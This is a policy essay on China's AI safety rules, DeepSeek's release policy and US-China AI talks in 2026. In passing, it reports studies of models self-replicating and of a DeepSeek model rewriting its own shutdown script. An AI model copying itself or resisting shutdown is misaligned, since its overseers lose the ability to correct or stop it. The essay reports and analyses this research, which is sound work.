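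Researchers in Zhou's laboratory put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might look useful, such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources. They recorded whether each model identified a reason to act, formed the intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy worked. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A regulator could base a test for loss of control on this study, which the chair of the committee that would write the standard already knows well.

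Spending is harder to compare. In October 2026, Caixin reported that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in its first projects. A year earlier, the China AI Safety and Development Association had no budget of its own. The comparison is a little unfair because the fund invests in companies, while the association is a network of institutions that pay their own researchers.

### A limit on exports

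Chinese officials have come closest to regulating dangerous capabilities in a draft rule on exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict the export of AI tools that help find software flaws. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), it would also restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

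The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure or defence systems, and that the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Officials have mostly used that phrase in speeches, often to foreigners. This time they used it to explain a legally binding measure, under which exporters have had to register covered technologies since the day it was announced.

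But the registration form is about trade. Exporters must state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it will cost. They do not have to submit a safety test. The draft covers neither use inside China nor foreigners who reach a Chinese model through an app or over the internet. Developers have the least control over technology after an open-source release, yet anything already open-sourced is exempt and future open-source releases would get an automatic licence. The spokesperson said this licence would let a company export as soon as it reports the export.

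In August, Graham Webster of DigiChina argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. The 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and officials insist on both even when they conflict. In the October draft, officials largely chose openness over control for open models.

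The size limit is also a crude substitute for a capability threshold. Eight days after the draft came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The size limit would cover this model but not a much smaller one trained to hack, unless the smaller one fell under the separate items on malicious code and software flaws.

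In July, Rebecca Arcesati could not tell whether talk of such restrictions came from worry about alignment or about losing know-how. The draft suggests that know-how was a large part of it, since the same list includes advanced solar cells and large polysilicon plants, which pose no alignment risk. The two cyber items seem to have a different motive, because a government protecting its industries would gain little from a complete ban on exporting malware generators, but neither item concerns AI that acts against its operators.

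### What companies do without a rule

Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks and "alignment checks". Five more companies signed the July 2025 update, and 13 signed separate commitments on agents in February 2026. Signing takes little effort, and no regulator checks whether the companies keep their promises.

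Outsiders can see only some of what the companies do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues mention a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but kept the results private. CAICT tested 15 coding models but left most of the results anonymous, as ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, points out. So customers can't avoid the two models CAICT rated high risk, and their makers face no public pressure to fix them. One exception is Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu, which had shared more about how it assesses risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from an American non-profit.

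Law seems to matter here. In the summer 2026 edition of the index, the institute credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, and its law covers models that might evade their developer's control. But even California's law requires companies to explain how they handle dangerous capabilities while letting them choose the thresholds.

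DeepSeek published a policy of this kind on 3 December 2026. The journalist Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer a model, modify it or shut it down, which is more precise than anything in a Chinese regulation. In each area the company places a new model in one of three tiers:

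| Tier | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and proof of a sufficient margin below the "red line" |

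The tiers are relative to what other published models can do. If a rival published a model that could guide a beginner through a cyberattack, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1. DeepSeek can reasonably argue that criminals would download the rival's model instead. That argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that resists shutdown can cause trouble wherever someone runs it, however many similar models exist.

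DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the filters it runs on its own servers, since a downloaded model comes without them. Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An official who assessed only the public chatbot would therefore probably underestimate how often the downloaded model does this. The committee that decides on release consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts when the company thinks it needs them.

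Concordia AI has tracked such behaviour over time. Its 2025 summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported that the highest score on its risk index had risen over a year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Risk scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in some areas and then fell, while those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout. In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia had launched a new version of its testing platform three weeks earlier, so part of that rise may come from changes in the tests rather than in the models.

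The May result is what we would expect if companies work on what regulators ask about. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to be good at training chatbots to refuse forbidden political questions, and training them to refuse requests for malware is much the same. Nobody requires these companies to make a model accept being switched off. But Concordia's platform also covers American models, so Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation.

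### From vague wording to binding rules

Defenders of China's record can answer that this is normal. Chinese regulators usually begin with a principle, let experts and standards committees work out the details, and write a binding rule once they know what to require. This process took about four years for labelling. On this view, the absence of a rule on loss of control in 2026 is weak evidence about priorities, and the new benchmark, working group and emergency guidelines are early steps toward a rule.

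A second part of the defence is that rules written for content can also be used to test for other risks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues argue that regulators could extend the pre-launch assessment, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks of the 2025 standard to catastrophic risks. They are right about the procedures, since companies already submit models and officials already review them. Adding weapons knowledge to the list of 31 risks would require a revised standard, not a new law. Extending the system to loss of control would be harder, because regulators would have to examine models without their filters, before public release and inside laboratories, where the 2023 rules do not apply.

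There is weaker support for the claim that vague official wording reliably hardens into binding rules. TC260 named chemical and biological weapons in its 2024 requirements for generative AI but removed them from a later draft, making the text vaguer. Singer and Sheehan describe cycles in which officials have loosened control when they thought China was falling behind. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not hurried to make new binding rules after those on generative AI. Successful examples such as labelling are also easier to remember than official phrases that never became rules, which few people track.

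The planned national AI law is the best sign of movement. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation. According to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised on 3 November to speed up the legislation itself, including a comprehensive basic law and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China still has no such law, and Wang gave no date for one.

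Scholars' model laws already cover the most serious AI risks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of the most powerful models and agents to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes that could result from loss of control. Another, at the China University of Political Science and Law, wants technical standards for the most advanced AI and legal responsibility for extreme risks. Legislators have ignored scholars' drafts before, but AI Safety in China concluded in the spring that a national law, if one comes, is now more likely to cover such risks.

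If a binding rule on loss of control took as long as the labelling rules did, it would arrive in early 2028, counting from TC260's warning in February 2024. The state can act within a few months when millions of people are about to use a product whose answers officials dislike, as it did with the chatbot rules of 2023.

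## What the evidence means for international talks

The agreements on AI between China and other governments are few, short and hard to check. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that created no new duties. A year later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump decided to open a government dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. How much other governments can expect from these agreements depends partly on how seriously Chinese leaders take the dangers they name.

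### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to American controls on chip exports. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

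That August, China announced plans for a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in November, but the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing that May, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different.

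*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the May visit had produced no signed document by mid-September. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the new dialogue began there, as part of the regular trade consultations. This arrangement brings in senior officials who already meet often, but it also lets either side bargain with AI safety in negotiations over tariffs and chips.

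The day after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh of the eight. The ministry also announced a further exchange on AI in November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

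### Two records of the same meeting

The Chinese and American sides have described each of these meetings differently.

| Meeting | American officials or press reports | Chinese official account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Strong objections to chip controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Shared guardrails" for advanced models | "Constructive exchanges" and a decision to hold a dialogue |
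| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with both sides adopting that term | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in major military decisions | A call by Xi to keep AI under human control |

After the Beijing meeting, Trump told reporters on his plane that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. The Next Web interpreted this as more a signal about procedure than a change of policy. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish guardrails. Four days later, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

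The gap was wider after Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a third result, an understanding on military AI, which Bessent called one of the major achievements of the trip on American television.

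*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a Xinhua account edited by Xiong (2026), reports that Xi asked for more communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account includes nothing about guardrails or military AI, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

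Xinhua may have left out the military understanding for lack of space, as it has shortened Xi's remarks on risk before. Or Chinese officials may have regarded it as a shared opinion rather than a commitment. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because China's record of the 2024 meeting included the nuclear statement. Either way, a foreign government would be unwise to rely on a Chinese promise that only Americans have reported. The agreements that China has also reported cover human control of nuclear decisions, a dialogue and an incident channel, but not guardrails.

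American accounts can also misstate China's position. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted the remark as openness to setting boundaries. Roytburg thought Xi was echoing speakers at the UN Security Council the day before, but Xi had been using the phrase since 2023. Trump was partly right, since Xi has never publicly proposed a limit on how capable AI may become.

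### What a promise costs

A government can say it fears AI whether or not it does. The political scientist James Fearon analysed the same problem for military threats in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or dangerous to abandon, for example because voters would punish a retreat. They can also sink costs by paying up front, for example by moving troops to a border.

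A signal is informative only if an insincere government would lose more than it gained by sending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 5 points from being believed. It loses 3 points by letting foreign experts test its models if it fears losing control of AI, because it would want many of those tests anyway, and 8 points if it doesn't. Only the government with that fear will invite the testers. Either government loses almost nothing by giving a speech, so both will give one.

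| Chinese statement or act | Cost if China did not mean it |
|---|---|
| "Always under human control" in speeches | Almost none, since no test could show a breach |
| The August 2024 promise of a second AI dialogue | Little: the talks lapsed without visible penalty |
| The 2024 nuclear statement | Embarrassment, but only if someone detected a breach |
| The incident channel | Little until a Chinese company has an incident to report |
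| The October 2026 draft ban on exporting malware generators | Some lost sales |
| Foreign testing of Chinese models before release | High, and China has not publicly offered it |

None of the agreements with the United States legally binds China. The export rule is the best example of a sunk cost, but it is still a draft and exempts open-source releases, where a limit would cost Chinese companies most.

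Chinese leaders have a harder time tying their hands with public promises than the elected leaders Fearon had in mind, because censors can hide a retreat from the public at home. But a commitment in a major Party document can also be hard to drop quietly. If the 2027 Party Congress report called for preventing loss of control of AI, Party committees throughout the country would have to study the phrase, and their members would notice if it later disappeared. That would be a stronger signal than another speech to foreign guests, but a weaker one than a rule that stopped a Chinese company from releasing a model.

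### The cost of being wrong

A foreign government that mistook Chinese positioning for concern about AI risk might relax its chip controls, or press its own companies to slow down, in return for a promise that nobody could check. If Chinese developers then carried on as before, that government would have given up part of its lead without making anyone safer. When Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

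The opposite mistake is to dismiss real concern as positioning. A government that did this would refuse talks or send officials with nothing to offer. Chinese scientists who had argued at home for working with foreigners would then have no results to point to. The government might also misread an accident. The Tsinghua Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, amid such mistrust, others could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

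Which mistake is worse depends on what a government is being asked to do. A step is worth taking if the probability that the concern is real is higher than

L / (G + L)

where G is the gain if the concern is real and L is the loss if it isn't. The following values are invented.

| Step | Gain if concern is real | Loss if it is not | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an incident channel | 20 | 1 | 5% |
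| Exchange methods for testing models | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Relax chip controls in return for a promise | 20 | 40 | 67% |

An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the concern was real would support the first two steps. One alarming essay in a Party journal would change none of the decisions, and the third step would be reasonable only with stronger evidence, such as a binding Chinese rule. Governments can therefore begin cooperating before they know what Xi thinks.

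McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. This protects the United States from making concessions in return for empty promises, but the pressure also makes Chinese statements harder to interpret. If, as Sheehan and Zhuang argue, the Party answers an attack before it considers a proposal, then hostile replies made under heavy US pressure are a poor guide to whether Chinese officials fear AI. The US Commerce Department tightened chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still raised human control there.

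### Where agreement is likely

Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals is the easiest subject for talks, because agreement is likely under every reading of Chinese priorities. Leaders would oppose giving terrorists a recipe for a pathogen whether they fear catastrophe, fear disorder or want to look responsible. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on biological and chemical weapons even in 2024. Bessent said in May 2026 that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". At the Security Council, Amodei proposed first banning the use of AI to make biological weapons and then building ways to verify promises.

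Cyberattacks are a harder subject for talks because each government suspects the other. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An agreement limited to non-state actors would let both sides avoid discussing what their own hackers do.

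The United States and China can agree more easily on statements about loss of control than on measures to prevent it. Delegates from both countries accepted at an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no country can handle alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations [NCUSCR], 2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". But the US president opposes new guardrails and China has no binding threshold for dangerous capabilities, so for now an agreement to prevent loss of control would not require either government to do anything.

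The incident channel could be useful even if Chinese leaders do not fear rogue AI, since both countries would want to know whether a break-in was an attack or an accident. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

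China's emergency guidelines grade incidents by the damage already done, which could cause friction over when one country should alert another. If an AI agent escaped to a foreign company's server but did no harm there, Chinese officials might not send an alert. American officials who learned of the escape later might conclude that China had hidden something important.

Both governments have already accepted human control over nuclear launch decisions, so a wider understanding on military AI seems achievable. But Bessent described what was agreed in Shenzhen inconsistently. In one sentence he said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another he applied the limit only to major operations. "Involved" is also a loose standard, since it would cover an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed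 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two armed forces are also due to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which may be more useful in an emergency than a general principle.

Open models are the most likely subject of a serious dispute. A safety agreement that restricted them would cut China's influence in the countries that use them, and Chinese officials would suspect that this was its purpose. China also has foreign allies on this issue. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had used an open Chinese model to fight off the OpenAI agents in July because closed American models had refused to help. However, no incident channel can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

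The published agendas do not include control of information. If China's leaders put order and censorship first, we might expect them to seek cooperation against deepfakes and rumours, which some Chinese experts do propose. But tools that trace the origin of a faked video can also help police find the author of a satirical one. According to Geopolitechs, the American complaints about misuse in 2024 probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, so American negotiators would have reason to be careful about such cooperation.

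### One sentence, two agreements

Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Negotiators might one day turn that into a sentence like this invented one:

双方同意在先进人工智能模型发布前加强安全测试。

If the two sides agreed to strengthen *anquan* (安全) testing of advanced AI models before release, the English text could call it "safety testing" or "security testing". If it used "safety testing", American officials would probably think of tests for help with weapons, deception and resistance to shutdown. A Chinese regulator could point to the existing content test for chatbots and raise the minimum number of questions from 2,000 to 3,000. Both governments could then truthfully report that they had kept the agreement, although no Chinese official had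 checked whether any model could be switched off. If the English text used "security testing", the Americans might think of protecting a model from thieves.

The same problem affects the incident channel. China's guidelines count misinformation that threatens national security among the most serious incidents, so a Chinese official could reasonably use the channel to complain that an American chatbot was spreading a political rumour. The Americans would regard that complaint as a demand for censorship.

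The American vocabulary is now ambiguous too. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and told reporters in September that China had agreed to do the same. The Chinese foreign ministry's list uses only "AI", and Xinhua's Shenzhen report used the American term only when summarising Trump. The literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, means AI far more capable than people. A Chinese reader could therefore take an agreement on "super intelligence incidents" to cover AI that does not exist yet.

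Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the September talks to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Negotiators could also avoid the disputed words by describing a test. For example, asking whether a model disables a script meant to shut it down leaves much less room for misunderstanding than asking about its "safety". The definition of loss of control in DeepSeek's December policy would be a convenient starting point because DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

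### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it a year later in Shanghai with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

One objection is that the organisation serves influence more than safety. Its membership and its main offer, access to technology, support this. So does Xi's instruction to Chinese scientists that month to raise the country's influence over international rules. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which is close to China's own complaint about export controls.

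One reply to this objection is that China has also supported bodies it does not run. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) praises the UN's new dialogue on AI governance and its independent scientific panel, whose co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, often warns about loss of control. The other is that countries that adopt Chinese models will need someone to tell them about flaws, which an organisation they belong to could do. If the organisation published test results for Chinese models, including bad ones, the objection would be much weaker. In the meantime, the organisation adds to the problem Xue Lan described to an American audience, in a remark collected by MIRI, that existing AI agreements are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

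Some Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington. According to Asia Times, they said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the launch in Shanghai.

### What Chinese experts expect

Most Chinese specialists who wrote about the China-US AI dialogue wanted modest, practical results. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several views published around Trump's May visit. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects: technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises for AI emergencies, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for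 an attack.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and turning the principle into detailed procedures for assessing risk. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid. He also listed other subjects, including loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes and jobs.

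Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods but would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She did not want safety to become an excuse for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and she wanted developing countries included. These conditions are close to the official position, and negotiators should probably expect to hear them.

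The strongest warning came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts usually link to the Ministry of State Security. The think tank said that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution. Four months later, the minister of state security omitted loss of control from his own list of AI risks. The warning may not have persuaded him, or he may have thought it belonged in a text about diplomacy.

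All these experts wrote when Xi was about to endorse talks or had just done so, so they had little reason to argue against them. Their specific requests are therefore better evidence of what they want than their optimism is. In September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, still called for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that China and the United States had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while AI incidents multiplied.

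Later that month the governments agreed to the incident channel that she and Cai had asked for. Bessent's list for November included exchanges on testing. By early December, the two sides had not announced any joint exercises, common definitions or agreed list of forbidden nuclear uses. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
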